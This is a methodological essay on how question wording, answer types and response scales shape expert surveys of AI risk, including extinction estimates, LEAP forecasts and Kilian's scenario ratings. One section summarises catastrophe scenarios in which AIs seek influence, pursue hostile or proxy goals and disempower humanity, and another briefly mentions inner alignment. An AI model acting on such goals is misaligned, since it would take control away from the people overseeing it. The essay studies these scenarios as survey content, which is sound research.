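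### Human extinction or disempowerment

The 2023 survey gave each respondent one of three questions about the risk that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
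| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The 100-year version has a slightly lower mean than the version without a limit, as it should, since a catastrophe within a century is also a catastrophe at some time. The loss-of-control version has a mean 3.2 points higher and a median twice as high, even though it should get the same answer or a lower one, because losing control of advanced AI is one way future AI advances could cause extinction.

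Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which is more than two and a half times its standard error. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 points, so the standard error is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per version, had the same medians and a similar gap between the means (15.7% and 20.5%).

The most likely reason is that a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, as in Tversky and Kahneman's result with the invasion of Poland. The phrase "inability to control" gives respondents a route to extinction that they would have to think of themselves if asked about "future AI advances." Any condition in the Kilian survey that includes an explanation could have the same effect.

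All respondents were also asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is well below the other three means, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Support theory would predict such a drop, because this question lists the other four outcomes instead of leaving them as an unnamed alternative. This comparison is less clean than the others because the questions also differ in what respondents are told to assume.

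These results can look stable or unstable, depending on the emphasis. AI Impacts stresses that every version had a median of at least 5%. If one random group's median is at least 5% for the next 100 years and another's is at least 5% for loss of control alone, the whole population's median should be at least 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route at any time. This reasoning is sound for a minimum, but it does not settle whether the typical answer is 5% or 10%, which may matter a great deal to someone who multiplies it by the number of lives at stake. Every version also presents the idea of extinction to respondents, so comparing the versions cannot show whether the idea alone raises the estimates.

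Some wording changes make little difference. For a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as the other half's (p = 0.56), and the team pooled them. The extra example barely changed the question's meaning, whereas "inability to control" named a cause.

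### Question order

Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones even if the wording stays the same. The most suggestive example in the AI Impacts survey is the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which came after questions about specific jobs. We can't tell whether this order affected the answers, because everyone who answered the FAOL question was asked about specific jobs first.

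The survey's public data would allow such a test. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated everyday concerns about AI, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, before the survey first mentioned extinction. AI Impacts cites this as evidence that the survey does not dwell on extinction. Because chance decided who saw those concerns, anyone could also check whether the two halves answered the final extinction question differently. Rating everyday harms might make respondents more worried, or it might make extinction seem far-fetched by comparison.

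Order is likely to matter in a form with 46 conditions, because people may judge later conditions against their first few ratings. A designer can shuffle the dimensions for each respondent so that no condition gains or loses from a fixed place in the form. Earlier ratings will still influence later ones, but the effect will be spread across all the conditions.

### When two good wordings disagree

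A designer who finds a gap between the answers to two versions of a question should first check whether both versions describe the same event. Extinction within 100 years and extinction at any time are different events, so different answers are not a problem. The two forms of the HLMI question describe the same event and differ only in what the respondent fills in. HLMI and FAOL fall in between, which is why people still argue about the gap between them.

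If both questions describe the same event, it is simplest to report both results, but readers tend to pick one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Sarma and colleagues also lead with the HLMI date, 2047, and mention full automation later, among the limitations.

Averaging prevents this kind of selective quotation. It is reasonable if there is no reason to prefer either version, but the result depends on which versions the designer wrote. If the survey had included two fixed-years forms and one fixed-probabilities form, all weighted equally, the average date would have been later without any change in opinion. Adamczewski would also average HLMI and FAOL, and points out that Grace and colleagues keep those two apart while merging the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities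 forms. Anyone who objects on principle to averaging across wordings would have to keep all of them separate.

The gap can also be treated as a finding in itself. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable". On this view, many respondents have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, using cues in the question. This fits the evidence well, because someone who firmly believed that HLMI had an even chance of arriving in 20 years could easily give the same answer to either form of the question.

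When two wordings give different numbers, it is best to run the scenario model with each. Suppose a second wording had given fast takeoff an average likelihood of 30 instead of 45. If fast takeoff kept its place among the most worrying conditions with either number, the analyst could use the average and mention the gap. If its place changed, the ranking would depend on the wording, and the analyst should say so instead of reporting only the average of 37.5. Close agreement between the two versions would be only partly reassuring, because both could share a flaw that comparing them would not reveal.

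## Probability, plausibility, ranking or best match

Respondents also need to know what kind of answer to give. The same person can truthfully give very different answers about fast takeoff, depending on whether they are asked how likely it is, how believable it is or what other experts will say about it. The table gives one imaginary respondent's answers.

| What the survey asks for | Question about fast takeoff | Answer |
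|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is a fast takeoff by 2100? | 20% |
| Plausibility | How believable is a fast takeoff? | 70 out of 100 |
| Rank | Where does it come among the four takeoff conditions, from most to least likely? | Third |
| Best match | How likely is it that "fast" will be the closest of the four descriptions? | 25% |
| Conditional probability | If today's machine-learning methods are enough for advanced AI, how likely is a fast takeoff by 2100? | 30% |
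| Forecast of others' answers | In 2100, what percentage of experts will say that takeoff was fast? | 26% |

A probability needs an event and a deadline. A condition is plausible if the respondent can see how it might come about and knows of nothing that rules it out. Mutually exclusive options can all be highly plausible, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. For example, each face of a fair die is a perfectly plausible result, but its probability is one in six.

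A rank gives the order of the scenarios but not the distances between them, so a scenario ranked third could have a probability of 2% or 20%. The best-match answer is higher than the probability because it includes near misses. This respondent sees a 5% chance that AI will improve itself to superintelligence in about three weeks. That is too slow to meet the definition of "fast", but it is closer to "fast" than to anything else on the list.

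A conditional probability applies only to futures in which a stated condition is true. A respondent's forecast of other experts' answers depends partly on how accurate the respondent thinks those experts are. For example, suppose a respondent gives fast takeoff a 20% probability and expects 90% of the other experts to say "fast" if takeoff is fast and 10% to say so if it isn't. The respondent would then forecast that 26% of them will say "fast" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%).

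### Plausibility in percentages

Kilian asked respondents for probability, plausibility and ranking at once. In *Scenario Mapping*, Kilian told them they could think of "plausibility" more than probability because the conditions were so uncertain, but gave them percentage bands in the same sentence. In *Instructions*, Kilian asked them to "rank the likelihood (plausibility)" of each condition and assured them that the project had nothing to do with forecasting or statistics. The worksheet Kilian offered as an alternative had a column headed "Plausibility for X to occur" next to a scale labelled "Likelihood".

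Kilian's call for participants, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, included a footnote saying that "the entire point is ranking". But respondents could tick "very likely" for all four takeoff conditions, which would leave them unranked. Kilian and colleagues also told respondents to evaluate each condition independently, whereas ranking requires comparing them. Independent rating suits plausibility better, because a respondent can judge whether one condition is believable without comparing it with the others.

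The questions for each dimension added to the confusion. One asked which developments "could cause" unexpected gains in AI's abilities, and another asked who would "most likely be the first" to develop advanced AI. A respondent might reasonably think that unused computing power, a new insight and a new kind of data could all cause such gains, but only one developer can be first. A new insight averaged 71 for likelihood, and companies and research institutions averaged 70. Although these scores are close, the first is about a possible cause of unexpected gains and the second is about who will develop advanced AI first.

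The deadline was unclear too. *Instructions* gave the frame of reference as an uncertain year between 2030 and 2100, then mentioned 2030 to 2070, then asked respondents not to treat 2070 as a cutoff. *Scenario Mapping* gave 2045 to 2100. This matters little for plausibility, but a fast takeoff could be much more probable by 2100 than by 2070.

Kilian and colleagues still reported some of the results as probabilities. They described the average of 66 for advanced AI in 20 to 40 years as "almost 70 percent probability", and called goal alignment problems and system failures "74 percent likely". They also took the low scores for fast takeoff (45) and centralized diffusion (38) as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the standard arguments about AI risk. The ratings do suggest that respondents found fast takeoff less credible than either moderate condition. But they are weak evidence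 that belief in fast takeoff had fallen since earlier surveys, because someone who rates a scenario's plausibility at 45 may give it a probability of 10%.

Kilian later regretted the wording and told a critic that in any future version "I most certainly will not ask likelihood questions", because they made people think about probability, which would require more precise questions. Removing the word "likelihood" would help only if the percentages were removed too, because a respondent who sees "60–80%" will probably think of a probability whatever the heading says.

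### When impact depends on circumstances

The critic who had distinguished an anticipated fast takeoff from a surprise one also doubted that people could rate the impact of a single condition. The impact often depends on circumstances such as whether a takeoff was anticipated, so the critic expected Kilian to get either uncertainty or vague guesses. People who work on AI governance tend to think about particular courses that AI development might take, and the critic thought Kilian would learn more by asking them to describe those.

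Kilian conceded that impact was hard to judge, but replied that the aim was only to sort conditions into broad categories, and that for this purpose an AI researcher's opinion was "much more trustworthy than a random guess". Kilian also hoped to hold a workshop where experts would judge how one condition in a pair might affect the other.

The objection matters because respondents who agree about how harmful each kind of fast takeoff would be can still give different overall ratings. Suppose two respondents both give a surprise fast takeoff an impact of 95 and an anticipated one an impact of 55. One thinks a fast takeoff would have a 75% chance of being a surprise, and so rates its impact at 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 55 = 85. The other puts that chance at 25% and rates the impact at 65, which is 20 points lower.

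Kilian's reply is good enough for large differences. Different assumptions about surprise could hardly explain all of the 68-point gap in average impact between fast and slow takeoff, but they could easily explain a ten-point gap. Questions about pairs would have helped by stating the circumstances first, but the published model averages the separate ratings instead.

Some impact ratings were also partly rankings. In the call for participants, Kilian told respondents to choose the best or worst option available in each dimension, so someone who thought all three alignment problems would be disastrous still had to call one of them the best. Inner alignment, the problem of an AI learning a different goal from the one its developers trained it for, and multipolar diffusion both averaged 56. But respondents who followed the advice compared inner alignment with the other two alignment problems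 and multipolar diffusion with two other ways of spreading AI, so the equal scores are weak evidence that they considered the two equally harmful.

A single rating also hides mixed expectations. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. On a scale from harm to benefit, someone who thinks these outcomes are equally likely might choose the middle, as would someone who expects AI to change nothing.

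### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional question specifies the circumstances respondents should assume. Murphy and colleagues asked experts about white-collar jobs in the United States. The median expert expected these jobs to grow by 2% from January 2025 to December 2030, well below the 6.8% suggested by the recent trend. Experts may have expected AI to replace workers, or they may have expected a weak economy for other reasons. Murphy and colleagues therefore planned to ask for job growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Sharply different forecasts would mean that experts linked jobs to AI progress, though not necessarily as cause and effect, since a future with rapid AI progress might differ in other ways too.

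No condition specifies every detail of a scenario. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that, even when assuming no extra precautions, experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm.

For several questions, Kilian's *Scenario Mapping* asked respondents to assume that transformational AI will happen or has already happened, an instruction they could easily miss. One of these questions, about capability, included a "low" condition in which AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022. Anyone who applied the assumption should have given that condition a likelihood near zero, but the average was 27. Some respondents probably forgot the assumption or never saw it.

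### Five routes to catastrophe

Researchers can also use a conditional question to compare dangers without asking how likely a catastrophe is. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) did this in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

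| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence |
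| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe |
| Misuse | People intentionally misuse AI, other than in a war that AI helped bring about |

The descriptions included exclusions so that each catastrophe would count under only one scenario. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledge that this did not fully work. They do not state in their summary whether each person's answers had to add up to 100%, but the average answers come close. The five scenarios averaged between 15% and 18% each and "other" averaged 25%, so the total was between 100% and 115%. This is far below the 188 for the four takeoff conditions in the Kilian survey.

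The "other" option had a median of 20%, the highest of the six, compared with 10% to 12.5% for the named scenarios. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Without the option, respondents would have assigned that probability to the named scenarios, and the results would not have shown that researchers were worried about something else.

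Respondents disagreed widely, even though the averages were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. An equal split among six options would give each about 17%, so some respondents may have started there and adjusted only a little. But many individual answers were far from an equal split, so the averages are similar largely because different people worried about different scenarios.

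The condition was also unclear. The survey defined a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI could have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had meant to include such cases but agreed that they should have made this clear. A respondent recalled being unsure about them.

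Conditional answers are also easy to mistake for changes in overall risk. The probability of the superintelligence scenario, given that a catastrophe has occurred, is

*P*(superintelligence catastrophe) / *P*(any AI catastrophe).

Suppose a researcher gives a 2% chance to a superintelligence catastrophe and an 8% chance to any AI catastrophe. The conditional probability of a superintelligence catastrophe, given that some AI catastrophe occurs, is then 25%. If the researcher becomes more worried about war and misuse and raises the total to 16%, the conditional probability falls to 12.5%, even though the estimate for superintelligence is still 2%. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warn that this may only mean that other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

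### How a vote share became a probability

In their report of November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented a forecast of vote share as a probability. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely mirror LEAP's rapid scenario, rather than its slow or moderate one. But Bouchard noticed that the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

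titotal then worked out how far the two numbers could differ. Let *p* be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid, *h* the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and *f* the share who will choose it even if it isn't. The expected vote share is

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't (values like those in titotal's examples). The expected vote share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. According to titotal, LEAP scores the question by squared error, so the respondent's best answer is 36%, even though they expect the actual share to be either 90% or 20%. If the score used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

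The same formula can be used in reverse to infer belief in rapid progress from a vote share of 23%. The table assumes that respondents understood the question and had the same expectations of the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Belief implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
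| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The published figure could therefore reflect a belief anywhere from 4% to 28%, or outside that range under other assumptions.

The researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, which would leave no undisputed fact with which to score the forecasts. Murphy defended the use of *intersubjective resolution*, in which a group's later judgement serves as the correct answer. This allows researchers to reward accuracy, and the group's judgement may be better than any one member's. Ezra Karger, also an author of the report, gave the example of Bob, who will say "rapid" no matter what happens. Bob's own opinion is of little use, but he can still usefully forecast what his peers will say.

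titotal accepted that scorable questions have value, but replied that one question cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognise it. It could also come from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random.

Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought that someone who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%. But under squared-error scoring, the best answer is 51%, which is the probability the researchers want. The method can therefore work when everyone will agree about what happened and respondents understand the scoring. Neither is a safe assumption for LEAP's scenarios, since people already disagree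 about what AI can do today.

By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the survey question, but we still don't know how each panelist understood that question. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too. Karger pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report.

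titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then adding questions that researchers can score. Panelists could estimate how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would agree with them if progress really were rapid. LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence also avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because the outcome is a majority vote that either happens or doesn't. Even so, an answer still depends partly on how far the respondent trusts the panel. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

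### Matching the question to its use

Calculating expected harm or planning for the most likely future requires probabilities of defined events by a deadline. Plausibility ratings are enough for deciding which conditions to keep in a scenario exercise, and they suit Kilian's stated aim well. Respondents could choose from answers such as "hard to believe" and "easy to believe". If the model requires numerical input, the analyst can convert these answers into scores and report them as scores, not probabilities.

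Ranking works for choosing two or three conditions from one dimension to study in depth. It does not suit a model that compares conditions from different dimensions, such as fast takeoff and an arms race, because the top-ranked condition in one dimension may be less plausible than the third-ranked condition in another. Best match suits long descriptions that will never come true in every detail, if the list includes something close to what each respondent expects.

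Conditional questions are well suited to measuring impact and to conditions that influence each other. Asking about every pair of conditions would make the survey far too long, so a designer could ask only about the few pairs that most affect the result.

Asking respondents to forecast others' answers is useful when the survey is about expert opinion itself, or when no later event can settle the question. One reader of titotal's post said that researchers often ask about other people's views to reduce the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. Someone who would hesitate to call their employer's technology dangerous may be willing to say that many colleagues think so.

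## Response scales and answer options

Even a respondent who understands "fast takeoff" and knows what kind of answer the question calls for has to choose from the options offered. Choosing "likely" from a fixed list is quicker than deciding between 62% and 68%, and the extra precision adds little if the respondent has no reason to prefer either number. Kilian wanted 92 ratings in ten minutes, which left little time for exact percentages.

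The cost is precision. If one answer covers 20% to 40%, people who believe 22% and 38% look the same. Much of this error disappears in an average. When beliefs spread evenly across a band of width *w*, the midpoint misses them by a standard deviation of

*w*/√12,

which is 5.8 points for a 20-point band. Across 79 independent answers, the error in the average falls to about 0.65 of a point. But errors cancel only if beliefs lie on both sides of the midpoint. If nearly everyone who picks "5–20%" believes about 6%, the midpoint of 12.5% is too high for nearly all of them, and more respondents won't help.

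Precision matters more when researchers use each person's forecast separately. Friedman, Baker and colleagues found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) that rounding forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into broad categories made them less accurate. This was true even without extreme probabilities or short time horizons. But those forecasters had time to research their questions, while Kilian's respondents answered within seconds and probably had little precision to lose.

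Respondents also learn from the answer options what the researcher regards as normal. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) showed this in *Response Scales* by asking German adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from options ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Of those given the shorter times, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the longer times. People seem to assume that the middle option describes the average viewer, and place themselves relative to it.

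Both versions of Kilian's likelihood scale have an even chance as the middle option, which is an odd midpoint for rating a list of alternatives. If only one of four takeoff conditions can occur, their probabilities average at most 25%. The ratings totalled 188 for the four takeoff conditions and 151 for the three time bands, close to the 200 and 150 that would result from picking the middle option every time. Respondents may have drifted towards the centre of the scale, but they could also have produced these totals by rating plausibility instead of probability.

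### Two likelihood scales

Kilian circulated at least two sets of bands, one in the *AI Alternative Futures* worksheet and another in the online form, *Scenario Mapping*.

| Worksheet answer | Band | Form answer | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 11–40% | Unlikely | 20–40% |
| Even chance | 41–60% | Even chance | 40–60% |
| Somewhat likely | 61–90% | Likely | 60–80% |
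| Highly likely | 91–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |

An analyst who needs a number can use the midpoint of the chosen band, but the same belief then produces different numbers on the two scales.

| Respondent's belief | Midpoint on the worksheet | Midpoint on the form |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | No band |
| 15% | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| 35% | 25.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 50 |
| 85% | 75.5 | 87.5 |
| 98% | 95.5 | No band |

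For a belief of 15%, the difference is 13 points, which is more than the ten-point gap between the average likelihoods of fast takeoff and either version of moderate takeoff. Neither scale is wrong, but an analyst combining answers from both would have to convert each scale's answers separately.

The form has no suitable answer for a respondent who sees a 2% chance that a lone developer will build the first advanced AI. The nearest option is "Very unlikely", whose midpoint is more than six times the respondent's estimate. If such people skip the question instead, the average includes only those who find a lone developer more likely. The form's bands also share their edges, so an estimate of exactly 20% could be recorded as 12.5% or 30%. People like round numbers, which makes this overlap a bigger problem.

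Kilian credited the likelihood values to a risk scale from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and the worksheet also cites that scale. However, the form's outer bands match Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for expressing likelihood. The directive has two further bands, for "almost no chance" (1–5%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). Kilian may have dropped them because near-certainty seemed out of place in speculative questions. That reason is fair at the top of the scale but weaker at the bottom, because most options in a list of alternatives have to be false.

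### What "likely" means

The percentage bands help only if respondents use them. The worksheet's menus contain only words, and the percentages are in a separate list further down the sheet. On the form's opening page, the bands are in a section for people who want "further details", so respondents who skipped it may have relied on the words alone.

People disagree about what words like "likely" mean. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research. Many studies find that each person uses a word consistently, but this is disputed, because a word's meaning can change with context.

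Friedman and colleagues describe how a verbal estimate of probability was seriously misunderstood in 1961. A military review gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who had worked on the review, expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but President Kennedy took it to mean favourable odds.

Official definitions also differ between organisations. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% at NATO. An 85% chance is "likely" under all three definitions but "very likely" on Kilian's form.

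EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises research by David Budescu and colleagues on how people interpret the IPCC's probability terms. Readers often assigned the terms different probabilities from those in the IPCC's table, and showing them the table helped only slightly. Some reversed the order of the terms. Readers also interpreted terms for high probabilities as lower than intended and terms for low probabilities as higher.

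When respondents choose a phrase to match their belief, the recorded answer will be too extreme if they read the phrase as less extreme than the analyst does. Suppose a respondent thinks a scenario has a 25% chance of happening and takes "very unlikely" to mean 25%. The respondent chooses "very unlikely", and the analyst records 12.5%, the midpoint of the range assigned to that option.

Readers understand probability terms much better when the numbers are printed next to the words than when they are in a table elsewhere. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this with 924 people and the terms from the US intelligence directive. Some read phrases such as "very unlikely (05–20%)", while others had to click or hover to see the numbers, or had no numbers at all. With the numbers in the text, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time,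 compared with 32% without any numbers. Having to click or hover to see the numbers made little difference. The study tested people reading statements, but the lesson also applies to survey menus, so each option should include its range.

Scales that use only numbers also have problems. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to collect thousands of probabilities from cancer specialists, who marked their answers on a line labelled only with 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists disliked having so few labels, and when they marked several answers on the same line, they seemed to space them to look attractive. The researchers then switched to a scale with both words and numbers, which let the specialists give many answers quickly.

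### Which way the impact scale points

The impact scale has a more basic problem, because Kilian's documents disagree about what a high answer means.

| Document | One end | Middle | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet | Greatly increase security | No effect | Greatly decrease security |
| Call for participants | Greatly increase risk | Not stated | Decrease risk |
| Form | High positive | No change | High negative |

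"Greatly increase" is therefore the most favorable answer on the worksheet but the least favorable in the *AI Alternative Futures* call for participants. The worksheet's options don't mention security, so a respondent who had just read the call could easily choose "greatly increase" for an arms race, meaning that it would greatly increase the danger.

The effect of such mistakes is easy to estimate. Suppose everyone thinks a condition deserves an average score of *m* out of 100, where 100 is the most harmful, but a share *r* of respondents read the scale backwards. The recorded average is

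(1 − *r*)*m* + *r*(100 − *m*).

If respondents who read the scale correctly average 90 and one in ten reads it backwards, the overall average falls to 82. All averages move towards 50, but they stay in the same order if the same minority misreads the scale for every condition. The order may change if some conditions are easier to misread. On the worksheet, one race condition says that cooperation "increases" and another that the race "intensifies". Respondents may be drawn to answer "greatly increase" to both, thinking of security in the first case and danger in the second.

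Most respondents probably read the scale in the intended direction. The arms race averaged 86 for impact and slow takeoff averaged 20, and these scores would have been much closer if many respondents had reversed the scale. Still, options such as "much safer" and "much more dangerous" would have removed the problem without making the survey longer.

### Neutral answers and "don't know"

A respondent might choose "no effect" because they think the condition would change nothing, because they think its benefits and harms would cancel out, or because they have no idea what would happen. If the survey records only that midpoint answer, an analyst cannot tell which reason applied.

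Kilian's instructions gave the neutral answer another meaning. If the impacts in a group were all positive, all negative or neither, respondents were to "leave neutral" or pick the most and least extreme. Someone who thought all three alignment problems were equally disastrous could follow this advice and mark all three as neutral, giving them scores near 50 instead of near 95. This may partly explain why inner alignment averaged only 56 for impact, although it's impossible to tell from the published averages how many people did this.

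Neither the worksheet nor the form's instructions include a "don't know" answer. In the call for participants, Kilian told people to skip any question they were unsure about, which serves much the same purpose. But a blank may also mean that the respondent ran out of time, and some unsure respondents will choose the middle instead. Suppose that 30 of the 42 people who rated impact rate a condition 85 on average and the other 12 don't know. The overall average is 85 if those 12 leave it blank, but 75 if they choose the middle (50).

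The likelihood scale has the same weakness in its "even chance" option. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know, rather than that the probability is 50%. They and their colleagues reported a year later that people gave fewer such answers when they saw a numerical scale from 0 to 100% than when they had to come up with a number themselves, but an option worded "even chance" reintroduces the phrase.

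Some respondents choose 50% to mean "I don't know," and defining the number may help. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, respondents read that 50% means "equally likely as unlikely" before they gave any forecasts. This should stop some people from using 50% to express ignorance, but a person with no information may still feel that the definition fits exactly.

A separate "don't know" option works better, though it also gives tired respondents an easy way to avoid answering. Saeri and colleagues included one when they asked how vulnerable different groups were to AI risks and how responsible those groups were for addressing them. They also let experts skip whole areas outside their knowledge, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

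### Percentages and odds for very small risks

The answer format can greatly affect estimates of a probability that may be tiny. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of various catastrophes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, along with a survey of 912 college graduates from the general public. The relevant event is human extinction by 2100. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute.

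The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample about ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning at some point in life and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
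|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When answering in percentages, the public put the chance of extinction from any cause at 5%, but the same people gave an answer hundreds of thousands of times lower in another format. The 5% had looked sensible because it fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

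The test does not show that the odds format alone caused the drop, because the examples changed too. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people tend to find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone with a vague sense that extinction is unlikely might therefore give a lower number when answering in odds, but hardly one 750,000 times lower. The examples probably caused most of the drop, since several of them showed respondents what a very small probability looks like.

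Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). When the researchers removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger thought these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% is a considered estimate.

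Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. People mostly see percentages between about 5 and 95 in everyday life, so 15% can seem reassuringly small.

Examples may improve accuracy, and researchers can test this with risks whose true size they know. Karger tested it on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. The actual figure is around one in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, and estimates of the risk of extinction from AI cannot be checked against past cases, as estimates for stings can. The institute had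 begun a larger experiment, but Karger did not yet know which method worked best.

No one had tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as another reader replied, a gap this large could shrink a lot and still matter. Even a tenfold drop would reduce the AI Impacts survey's median from 5% to 0.5%.

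Murphy, replying to Bouchard's criticism of LEAP, distinguished this result from ordinary framing effects and called it a measurement problem in forecasting low probabilities. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy because rewording the question would not help someone who cannot tell one in a thousand from one in a million. A good split-sample test on experts would use four versions, two with percentages and two with odds, and include examples in one of each.

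The Kilian conditions are mostly broad developments, such as an arms race, so a scale that cannot distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million does little harm. A survey about extinction needs more options at the low end, such as "less than 0.1%" and "0.1–1%". But Schwarz's experiments suggest that adding several low options would also make very low answers look more normal.

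### A severity scale with thresholds

The five severity levels that Saeri and colleagues used, from negligible to catastrophic, had thresholds in ten areas of harm. Those for the top three levels include the following:

| Level | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
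| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

A loss of $50 billion fits none of these levels because Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion without raising the top of "severe". They made the change after the pilot test showed that some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage each year.

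Thresholds are also hard to make equivalent across harms. The scale counts both "authoritarian lock-in" and a million deaths as catastrophic, though Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The scale did not cover some harms. Experts rating harm to AI systems, for example, had to adapt the human rights column, and they found this so difficult that Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

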